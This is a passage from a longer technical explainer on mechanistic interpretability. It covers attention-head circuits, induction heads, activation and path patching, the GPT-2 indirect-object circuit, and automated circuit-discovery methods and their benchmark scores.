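Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that the four matrices of an attention head act as two. If $x_i$ is the residual vector at position $i$, written as a row, then

$$\text{match}_{i,j} = x_i\, W_{QK}\, x_j^\top, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j\, W_{OV}$$

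where $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top$ is the QK circuit, $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$ is the OV circuit, and $a_{i,j}$ is the attention weight that results from the match. Researchers can therefore study the two circuits separately.

Elhage and colleagues did this in small models with one or two attention layers and no MLP layers. In a one-layer model, each head links three words. For example, when the current word is "in", a head may attend back to "keep" and raise the probability of "mind". The same head may help produce "keep ... at bay". But the OV circuit raises "mind" and "bay" whenever the head attends to "keep", whichever word it attends from, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many errors of this kind, which shows that an account of a mechanism can predict a model's mistakes.

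### Induction heads

With two layers, one head can use what another has written. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a repeated pattern. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, give Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". In its simplest form, the mechanism has three steps:

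1. At "Sally", a head in an early layer attends to the previous token and copies "Aunt" into the residual stream. The position now holds information about its own token and about the token before it.
2. At the second "Aunt", an induction head in a later layer builds its query from the current token, "Aunt". Its keys contain each position's previous token, so the best match is the position of "Sally".
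3. The induction head's OV circuit copies "Sally" to the last position, which raises the logit of "Sally".

A head can change another head's queries, keys or values. The previous-token head changes the induction head's keys, which Elhage and colleagues call K-composition. In their two-layer models, induction heads worked even on repeated sequences of random tokens, so the heads don't depend on which words usually follow each other. The matching is looser in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads match names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular.

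A heatmap of the induction head's attention weights correctly shows that the second "Aunt" attends to "Sally", but not why, because the explanation lies in the previous-token head. Elhage and colleagues suggest that gradient attribution could miss this too. When the induction head puts nearly all its attention on "Sally", the softmax is saturated, so a small change in the key barely affects the weight. The first "Aunt" could then get a low attribution score, even though the match depends on it.

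### Activation patching

To find out which components matter for a behaviour, researchers often use activation patching, which copies a component's output from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe a procedure with three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store the outputs of its components.
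2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's output with the stored one.

Suppose that the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" is 3 on the clean run, -1 on the corrupted run and 1 after patching. The component's effect is then

$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{1 - (-1)}{3 - (-1)} = \frac{2}{4} = 0.5$$

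The component restores half of the difference between the two runs. A component's clean output already reflects the outputs of earlier components, so the effects of an early component and a later one that depends on it can overlap. The effects of the other components therefore don't necessarily add up to the remaining half.

Patching detects only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with a prompt about the Colosseum. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre finds the components that deal with landmarks, while translating the prompt into Italian finds those that deal with language. Neither change would find a component that only makes the model name a place, because the answer is a place in every version of the prompt.

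The direction of patching matters as well. Researchers can copy clean values into the corrupted run, as above, or corrupted values into the clean run. Suppose an output depends on two components, A and B, and we patch only A:

| Patch | The output needs both A and B | Either A or B is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Clean A into the corrupted run | No effect | Restores the behaviour |
| Corrupted A into the clean run | Breaks the behaviour | No effect |

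So copying clean values tests whether a component is sufficient, and copying corrupted values tests whether it is necessary. The bottom right cell shows the same problem as the "awful" and "dreadful" example, but with components instead of words.

### Zero, mean and resampled values

Researchers can also replace a component's output with a value meant to remove the component's information, rather than with a clean output. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, mean ablation uses the component's average output over many prompts, and resampling uses its output on another prompt.

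The choice can reverse a result. Suppose a head writes 9 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 11 when it is plural, and a later component reads the difference from 10. On a prompt with a singular subject, the replacements have these effects:

| Replacement | Value written | Signal that the later component reads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | -1 (singular) |
| Zero | 0 | -10 (singular, ten times as strong) |
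| Mean | 10 | 0 (no information) |
| Resampled from a plural prompt | 11 | +1 (plural) |

Here, zero ablation makes the signal it is meant to remove ten times stronger. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, and suspect that later components rely on the average value as a constant. Mean ablation avoids this problem, but the average may be a value that the head never produces. Resampling always inserts a value that the head does produce, but this replaces the head's information with different information instead of removing it. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend swapping in values from a well-chosen corrupted prompt, partly because this tends to keep the model closer to inputs like those it was trained on. Hase and colleagues raised the same concern about deleting words, which can give a model inputs unlike its training data.

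### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

Wang and colleagues used these tools to study how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 prompts, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. (It gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, because other words are also possible. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%, probably because it counts only cases where the name is the model's top choice.)

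A simple algorithm solves the task by finding all the names, discarding any that appears twice, and outputting the one left. Wang and colleagues propose that 26 heads carry out this algorithm. The table labels each head by its layer and position in that layer, counting from zero, and uses the Mary and John example.

| Group | Heads | Attends from → to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" → first "John" | Copies information about "John" to the next position |
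| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" → first "John" | Signals that the name is repeated, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" → "went" | Sends the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Last token → second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Last token → "Mary" | Copies "Mary" to the output |
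| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Last token → names | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Last token → names, in most cases | Takes over if the name movers are switched off |

The output of the induction heads here acts as a pointer to where "John" first appeared, though Wang and colleagues did not work out how. Induction heads usually copy the token that followed the earlier occurrence, but in this sentence that would produce "went", which doesn't help with the task.

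### Working backwards from the output

Wang and colleagues found the heads by starting at the logits and tracing the information back. Ordinary activation patching measures a head's total effect, because every later component reacts to the change. To isolate the effect on a chosen target, such as the logits or another head's queries, they introduced path patching. It changes one head's output, holds all the other heads at their original values, and lets the change reach only that target. The changed output came from a version of the sentence with three unrelated names, which has no right answer because no name is repeated.

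With the logits as the target, three heads stood out as raising the logit difference, and they put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues multiplied the vectors of various names by each head's OV matrix and converted the results to logits. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads strongly lowered the logit difference by reducing the logits of the names they attended to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which would reduce its loss on mistakes during training.

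The next target was the name movers' queries, since these determine which name they attend to. Path patching found the four S-inhibition heads, and patching all four at once moved the name movers' attention back towards "John". These heads could signal which name to avoid, which position to avoid, or both. To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences:

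| Signals from the S-inhibition heads | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Both as in the original | 3.55 |
| Name reversed | 1.77 |
| Position reversed | -0.99 |
| Both reversed | -3.16 |

Both signals affect which name the model predicts, but position has the larger effect. When Wang and colleagues reversed both, the model preferred the wrong name almost as strongly as it had preferred the right one.

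One step further back, they found the duplicate-token and induction heads, which supply the position signal, and then the previous-token heads that the induction heads depend on. Simpler patching would have missed much of the circuit. When Zhang and Nanda patched whole heads one at a time and measured the logit difference, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. They conclude that both path patching and extensive manual inspection were necessary. Algorithms now automate part of the search.

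The account also has gaps. Wang and colleagues left all the MLP layers switched on. Removing a single MLP layer usually did little harm, but removing all except the first made the wrong name more likely than the right one (a logit difference of -1.1). The 26 heads therefore can't do the task without the MLP layers. Wang and colleagues also treated the two possible orders of the names alike, but *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) found subtle differences between them. One mechanism works when the right name comes directly after "and", but not when it comes first.

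### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when the heads in circuit $C$ keep their normal outputs and every other head's output is replaced by its mean. $F(M)$ is the same quantity for the full model, and $C \setminus K$ is the circuit $C$ without the heads in $K$.

Faithfulness requires $|F(M) - F(C)|$, the gap between the model's performance and the circuit's, to be small. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's score of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

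Faithfulness is not enough, because a model might do the same job by two parallel routes. A circuit that contains only one of them would perform as well as the model and still leave out half of the mechanism. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to behave alike after the same damage:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C$$

In the example with two routes, removing the route we know about would ruin the circuit but not the model. There are too many sets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole groups of heads, and sets that a search algorithm built up to maximize the gap. The random sets and whole groups gave small gaps. But the search found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit failed this test. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and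 colleagues could not say what was missing.

Minimality requires every head $v$ in the circuit to make a difference in at least one situation. For each head, there should be a set $K$ such that

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ is large}$$

All 26 heads passed, but the threshold was low. Scores ranged from 0.04 (about 1% of the original logit difference) for two of the backup heads to 1.30 for a duplicate-token head.

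Faithfulness alone is not enough to judge a circuit, because a faithful circuit can still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers and fewer heads of two other types. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but it was clearly less complete, with large gaps even for random sets and whole groups of heads. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that leaving out negative heads raises a circuit's performance, which can hide that some helpful heads are also missing.

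Wang and colleagues also used the algorithm to predict a failure. If the model discards repeated names, repeating the right name should cause more errors. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. The figure was 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, so the extra sentence alone wasn't the cause. But taken literally, the algorithm would discard both names and output neither, whereas the model still gave the right name the higher probability in about 77% of the prompts that repeated "Mary". *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses such prompts to test how far the circuit extends beyond the original task. Other researchers have raised broader doubts about whether passing these tests shows how a model works.

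### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by accident. To check whether they had missed any copies of the name movers, they switched off all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Someone who saw only this result would conclude that the name movers hardly matter, although they have the largest positive direct effects on the output.

After the name movers were removed, other heads changed their output. Eight heads that had contributed little began to supply the right name. The negative name movers opposed that name less strongly, and one began to support it. Path patching avoids this problem because it holds all the other heads at their original values, so they cannot compensate.

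Backup heads take on most of their role only after another head is ablated, whereas the redundant words "awful" and "dreadful" are both in the film review from the start. An ablation therefore measures what the model does without a head, which can be very different from what the head contributes in a normal run.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that later layers also compensate for removed attention layers in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the compensation in that study was about 70%. At that rate, removing a component that adds 2 to the logit difference would lower it by only 0.6. An ablation would still detect the component but would make it look less than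 a third as important as it is.

### One behaviour or one output

An attribution explains one output, such as why a model called a particular review negative, whereas a classic circuit explains a behaviour over a set of similar prompts. All the scores for the name circuit are averages over sentences from 15 templates, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results provide no evidence about prompts outside the set used.

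Even within the set, an average can hide how a circuit performs on individual prompts. The circuit's average logit difference was about 3.1, but a circuit that scored 6.2 on half the prompts and 0 on the other half would have the same average. Rare errors also have little effect on the average. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), which still uses the 2022 head groups as its reference circuit, reports that GPT-2 small made 640 errors in 60,000 prompts. A circuit could miss the cause of all of them and still score well on faithfulness, so a user who asks why the model chose the wrong name in one sentence would need a more specific explanation.

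Researchers can also look for a separate circuit for each prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds these circuits first, then builds the circuit for a task from the components that appear in a chosen share of them. *Query Circuits* (2025) treats the circuit for a single prompt as the explanation. On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, circuits with 1.3% of the model's connections recovered about 60% of its performance on average.

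## How are circuits found automatically?

Wang and colleagues traced the name circuit by hand, one group of heads at a time, but checking every connection this way would take far too long. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. The graph has 158 nodes (144 heads, 12 MLP layers, the input and the logits), and each connection into a head counts as three edges because the head's queries, keys and values read the residual stream separately. Any subset of these edges is a possible circuit, so no algorithm can try every subset.

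*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides circuit research into three steps. Researchers first choose a behaviour, prompts that produce it and a number that measures it. They then choose the units of the graph, such as heads or single neurons. Finally, they patch repeatedly to remove the edges that the behaviour doesn't depend on. Automatic methods automate only the last step, so someone still has to work out what the remaining edges do. Most of these methods select edges with the same techniques that attribution methods apply to input tokens.

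### Removing edges one at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the algorithm that Conmy and colleagues introduced, needs pairs of clean and corrupted prompts and a threshold $\tau$. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store the output of every component.
2. Start with the whole graph and go through the components from the output back to the input. For each edge into a component, replace what the edge carries with its value from the corrupted run.
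3. Measure the KL divergence, a distance between two sets of probabilities, between the full model's predictions and those of the reduced model. If it rises by less than $\tau$, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.

Each test needs a forward pass, so a search of GPT-2 small can take up to 32,491 passes for every batch of prompts.

Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all from a circuit that other researchers had found by hand.

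Unlike leave-one-out, ACDC tests each edge after it has removed others. If two edges do the same job, it drops the one it tests first and keeps the other, so its circuit can be faithful but incomplete. Small increases in divergence can also add up, because each of thousands of removals may add almost $\tau$.

ACDC also never found the negative name movers when it used the logit difference, which rises when they are removed, and it found them with KL divergence only at very small thresholds. Its results depended on the choice of replacement values too. Conmy and colleagues tested it on two tiny transformers that a compiler called Tracr had built from short programs, so they knew the circuits in advance. ACDC did poorly with values from corrupted prompts but recovered both circuits perfectly with zeros.

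### One gradient for all edges

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these thousands of tests with an estimate, called edge attribution patching (EAP). Let $z_u$ be the output of component $u$ on the clean prompt $x$, and $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted prompt. Patching the edge from $u$ to a later component $v$ changes the input of $v$ by $z'_u - z_u$. The gradient of the measured number $f$, such as the logit difference, with respect to that input then gives an estimate of the effect:

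$$\text{EAP}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \nabla_v f(x)$$

Scoring every edge takes two forward passes, one on each prompt, to get the outputs, and one backward pass to get the gradients. The number of passes is the same however many edges there are. The edges with the largest absolute scores form the circuit.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses the same calculation that Shrikumar and colleagues had applied to input tokens. Their method, gradient times input with a baseline, multiplies the gradient by the difference between a token's embedding and a neutral embedding. EAP multiplies the gradient by the difference between two outputs of a component. Hanna and colleagues call the two formulas "essentially identical".

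EAP's estimates can be poor. Syed and colleagues compared them with the true effects of patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were typically about twice the true size. Even so, on two of three tasks, EAP was better than ACDC at recovering circuits that people had found by hand. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges that remain, since ACDC can correct some of EAP's errors and has far fewer edges to test.

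### Averaging gradients along a path

EAP fails when the output has levelled off. Suppose the output is $\min(1, 2a)$, where $a$ is the value an edge carries. If $a$ is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, the true effect of patching the edge is to lower the output from 1 to 0.

| Estimate | Slope | Predicted drop |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the clean point ($a = 1$) | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient at the corrupted point ($a = 0$) | 2 | 2 |
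| Average gradient from 0 to 1 | 2 for the first half, then 0 | 1 |

EAP uses the gradient at the clean point and concludes that the edge doesn't matter. Integrated gradients solve this problem for input tokens by averaging along a path, and Hanna and colleagues apply the same idea to edges in a method called EAP-IG:

$$\text{EAP-IG}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v f\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

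Here $x$ and $x'$ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. Hanna and colleagues use $m = 5$ steps, so the method needs five backward passes instead of one. In the example, the slopes at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 are 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0, so five steps give 0.8, close to the true value.

EAP-IG can also use KL divergence, which EAP can't. On the clean prompt, the model is compared with itself, so the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value. The gradient there is therefore also zero, and EAP would give every edge a score of zero. EAP-IG uses gradients on the blended prompts, where they are generally not zero.

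The formula blends the prompts, not the value that the edge carries. If $a$ rises with the square of the blend, for example, the slope stays at 2 for 71% of the path, and the score is 1.41 instead of 1. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out that an exact version would multiply each slope by the change in $a$ over that step, but they found that the two versions strongly agree in practice. Another variant blends the components' outputs layer by layer. According to Hanna and colleagues, it performs about as well but takes longer in deeper models.

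A set of high-scoring edges may not connect the input to the output, so Hanna and colleagues build the circuit backwards from the logits. At each step they look at the edges that lead into the circuit so far and add the one with the largest absolute score. At the end they delete dead ends. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, including subject-verb agreement, EAP-IG's circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as EAP's. Circuits based on exact patching effects sometimes did better than both.

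### Scores at each position

Most automatic methods score an edge for the whole prompt by adding up its scores at every token position. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors that result. First, positive and negative scores can cancel out, so an edge that scores 100 at one position and -100 at another totals 0 and looks irrelevant. Second, an edge that scores 1.5 at each of two positions outranks one that scores 2 at a single position, although the second edge has the stronger effect where it acts. On the name task, preventing this cancellation changed 17% of the edges in the top 1%, compared with 4% when only the sample of prompts changed.

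Haklay and colleagues extend EAP to score each edge at each position separately. They also score connections between positions, by patching a single query, key or value vector and calculating how the head's output changes. On the task about years, their circuits were as faithful as ordinary EAP circuits but had far fewer edges. Positions don't line up when prompts differ in length, so the method compares labelled stretches of text, such as the subject of a sentence. A language model can assign the labels.

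### Learning a mask

EAP and EAP-IG estimate the effect of each edge while all the others are intact, but a circuit leaves out thousands of edges at once. Mask learning tries to find a good set of edges as a whole. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024), every edge gets an adjustable number $z_{uv}$ between 0 and 1, and component $v$ receives the input

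$$\sum_u \left[ z_{uv}\, y_u + (1 - z_{uv})\, y'_u \right]$$

where $y_u$ is the output of $u$ in the current run and $y'_u$ its output on the corrupted prompt. A value of 1 keeps the edge, and a value of 0 replaces its signal. The model's own weights stay fixed. Gradient descent adjusts the mask to keep the predictions close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes the number of edges down to a target. At the end, the algorithm rounds each value to 0 or 1.

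Bhaskar and colleagues compared edge pruning with ACDC and EAP on the name task in GPT-2 small. Each circuit left out about 96.6% of the edges. The table shows each circuit's KL divergence from the full model, where lower is better, and how long each search took on one H100 GPU.

| Method | Divergence, 200 prompts | Time, 200 prompts | Divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time, 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
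| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

The circuits from ACDC and EAP did worse than choosing at random between the two names, which would give a divergence of 0.69. EAP did this badly despite its success at recovering hand-made circuits, which is possible because a circuit can share many edges with a known circuit without reproducing the model's output. The comparison did not include EAP-IG. Edge pruning took about the same time for both sets of prompts because it ran a fixed number of training steps.

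Edge pruning also worked on CodeLlama-13B, a model about 100 times as large as GPT-2 small. The task was to evaluate logical expressions made of "True", "False", "and", "or" and "not". A circuit with 1,041 of the model's 3,872,820 edges answered 79% of the questions correctly, compared with 82% for the full model. The search required 32 H100 chips. Bhaskar and colleagues interpreted only a small region of the circuit, and they warn that even a very sparse circuit in a large model can have hundreds of edges and remain hard to understand.

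Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, use a simpler mask for single neurons. They pass an adjustable score through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and make the curve steeper during training until it acts like a switch. The training objective is the circuit's prediction error plus a penalty on the sum of the mask values. The penalty's strength determines the circuit's size, so a researcher who wants circuits of several sizes normally has to train several masks.

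### A random budget at every step

Matryoshka Attribution, which Arora and colleagues published in September 2026, learns circuits of every size in one training run. Each part of the model, which can be a component or an edge, gets a score $s_i$ that starts at 0. With $n$ parts, one training step works like this:

1. Draw a random budget $k$ between 1 and $n - 1$.
2. Turn the scores into a mask, $\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k)$. Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and $c_k$ is the number that makes the mask values add up to $k$.
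3. Run the model with each part set to a mixture of $\alpha_i$ times its normal value and $1 - \alpha_i$ times its corrupted value.
4. Use the gradient to adjust the scores so that the output improves, for example so that the logit difference rises.

Suppose three parts have scores of 2, 0 and -2. Their mask values are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 with a budget of 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 with a budget of 2. Every value rises with the budget, so smaller circuits fit inside larger ones like Russian dolls, which give the method its name. After training, the $k$ parts with the highest scores form a circuit of size $k$, for any $k$.

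The method needs no penalty for circuit size. Arora and colleagues used 5,000 training steps for edges and 500 for whole components, and each step took one backward pass. Training older mask methods separately for each circuit size took about 50 times as much computation.

### The first step is a gradient attribution

Arora and colleagues also prove that, if training stops after one step, the method reduces to gradient attribution. All the scores start at 0, so every mask value in the first step is $t = k/n$, and the model runs on an even blend of normal and corrupted values. Let $g_i(t)$ be gradient times input for part $i$ in this blended run. It is the slope of the output $f$ with respect to the part's value, times the difference between its normal and corrupted values. If $\bar{g}(t)$ is the average of $g_i(t)$ over all parts, then

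$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_i} = t(1 - t)\left[ g_i(t) - \bar{g}(t) \right]$$

The factor $t(1-t)$ is the slope of the sigmoid where its value is $t$. The average appears because the mask values must add up to $k$, so raising the value for one part lowers the values for the others. Neither changes the order of the parts, so a single step ranks them by gradient times input.

The budget is random, so $t$ can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. Averaging over all values of $t$ gives

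$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_i}\right] \approx \frac{1}{6}\left( \mathrm{IG}_i - \overline{\mathrm{IG}} \right), \qquad \mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 6t(1-t)\, g_i(t)\, dt$$

with an error that shrinks as the number of parts grows. $\mathrm{IG}_i$ is an integrated gradient that gives more weight to the middle of the path. For the output $\min(1, 2a)$, the slope is 2 over the first half of the path, which carries half of the weight, so $\mathrm{IG}_i$ is again 1.

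Later steps go beyond integrated gradients because the scores are no longer equal. The gradients now come from a model in which the low-ranked parts already carry mostly corrupted values, so training can respond to interactions that a single gradient would miss. The proof for the average assumes plain gradient descent, but the default version uses Adam, an optimizer that rescales each update. Adam's first step depends mostly on the direction of each gradient and hardly on its size. In tests on whole components, the two optimizers performed about equally well.

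Bilodeau's impossibility theorem does not cover the trained scores because they are not complete. Adding the same constant to all of them leaves the mask unchanged, so their sum is arbitrary. A score may still fail to predict what a small change to a part would do.

### Attribution applied to internal parts

Much of automatic circuit discovery is thus gradient or perturbation attribution applied to components and edges instead of input tokens.

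| Method | Closest method for input tokens | Passes for one batch of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Deleting tokens one after another | Up to one forward pass per edge |
| EAP | Gradient times input | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| EAP-IG | Integrated gradients | About 6 forward, 5 backward |
| Edge pruning | Learning which tokens to blank out | One forward and one backward per training step |
| Matryoshka Attribution | Integrated gradients after one step, then a learned mask | One forward and one backward per training step |

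(The mask methods also need the corrupted values, which take an extra forward pass for each new prompt.)

Arora and colleagues describe attribution patching as a rediscovery of gradient times input. Newer attribution methods can also be applied directly to circuit discovery. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scores nodes and edges with a form of relevance propagation, the family that includes AttnLRP, as a drop-in replacement for integrated gradients.

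A search that learns its own strategy can still depend on attribution. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) used reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to teach a neural network to cut edges from GPT-2 small. After training on twelve behaviours, the network found circuits for seven new ones without further training. However, it chose only from the 3,000 edges that the attribution method EAP-IG had ranked highest for each behaviour. Its circuits for the new behaviours kept between 480 and 1,175 edges, and it did not match a separate search for each behaviour on circuit size or computation.

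EAP also relies on gradients, so someone who distrusts gradient attribution for tokens has little reason to trust EAP's ranking of edges more. Both methods can miss a saturated or redundant part, and the choice of corrupted prompt can change EAP's results much as the choice of baseline can change token scores. Circuit discovery can, however, identify connections inside the model, such as one between two heads, which token scores can't. It also allows a further test, in which researchers run the proposed circuit by itself and check whether it still produces the behaviour.

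### A common benchmark

Researchers used to test each new method on their own tasks with their own measures. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, set up a common test with four kinds of task:

- **Names:** sentences like the one about Mary and John.
- **Arithmetic:** addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits.
- **Simple multiple choice:** questions about the colour of an object, with the answer stated in the prompt.
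- **ARC:** school science questions with four choices, in an easy and a challenging set.

The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Not every model can do every task (GPT-2 small can do only the names task), so the benchmark uses 12 combinations of model and task. Each prompt comes with fixed corrupted versions. Researchers can develop a method on public data, but the official leaderboard uses a private test set, which includes, for example, names that don't appear in the public data.

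For a circuit $C$, let $m(C)$ be the logit difference when everything outside the circuit takes its corrupted value. $N$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ the empty circuit. Faithfulness is then

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

A value of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the empty one, and 1 means that it matches the full model. A method has to provide circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, which gives a curve of faithfulness against size. Mueller and colleagues calculate two scores from it:

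$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit with a fraction $k$ of the edges. CPR is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), CPR is suited to finding parts that help the model do a task, while CMD is suited to explaining everything the model does, including parts that hurt its performance.

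These are some of Mueller and colleagues' CMD results:

| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | Names, Llama | ARC challenge, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | – |
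| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

The dashes mark searches that needed too much time or memory. EAP-IG did best on average on both CMD and CPR. Information flow routes keep an edge if a component's output resembles the next component's input, and they were often little better than a random order. They don't test the effect of any change, so their weak results suggest that the causal information in gradients and patching matters.

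Exact patching did worse on Qwen than EAP, which only approximates it. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer prompts, and it tests each edge separately, so its results may not predict the effect of removing many edges together. The second reason also applies to EAP. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit for the name task and measured how well each method ranked the circuit's edges above the others, with 1 as a perfect score. Exact patching scored 0.28, compared with 0.73 for EAP and 0.44 for a random order.

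### What a score of 5.6 means

When Arora and colleagues wrote their paper, Matryoshka Attribution led the official CPR leaderboard with an average of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It beat the runner-up on every combination of model and task, by 46% to 343%.

A circuit can score above 1 if it produces a larger logit difference than the full model. Suppose helpful parts add 5 to the logit difference and negative heads subtract 2, so the full model reaches 3. If the empty circuit has a logit difference of 0, a circuit with only the helpful parts has a faithfulness of 5/3, or about 1.67. The logit difference has no upper limit, so very high scores at some circuit sizes can offset low scores at others.

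The high average shows that Matryoshka Attribution is very good at finding parts that promote the right answer, but not that its circuits behave like the model. A circuit with a faithfulness of 5.6 exaggerates the model's preference more than fivefold, and under CMD it would be 4.6 away from the ideal. Part of the method's lead also comes from the fact that Arora and colleagues trained it to maximize the logit difference, from which CPR is calculated.

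Methods get a worse CMD for correctly identifying strong negative parts. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) notes that such methods include these parts in their circuits because the parts' absolute scores are high. Including them lowers the circuits' faithfulness, which worsens the CMD.

Another problem is that the scale of circuit sizes gives large circuits more weight than small ones. Circuits with more than 50% of the edges take up half of the scale, while circuits with less than 1%, which people would have the best chance of understanding, take up only a hundredth. Even a random ranking of the edges scores about 0.25. Its faithfulness stays near 0 until the circuit contains about half of the edges, and must reach 1 when the circuit contains all of them. The benchmark joins these two points with a straight line, and the area below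 it is a triangle with a base of 0.5 and a height of 1.

Arora and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, compactness. It records how often a circuit still gives the right answer a higher logit than the wrong one, regardless of how much higher, and uses a logarithmic scale for size so that small circuits count for more. On this measure, the default version of Matryoshka Attribution either beat integrated gradients or came close behind, depending on which parts of the model it scored. A version that more often sampled small budgets beat integrated gradients on compactness but had a lower CPR than the default.

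## How does an attribution graph explain a single output?

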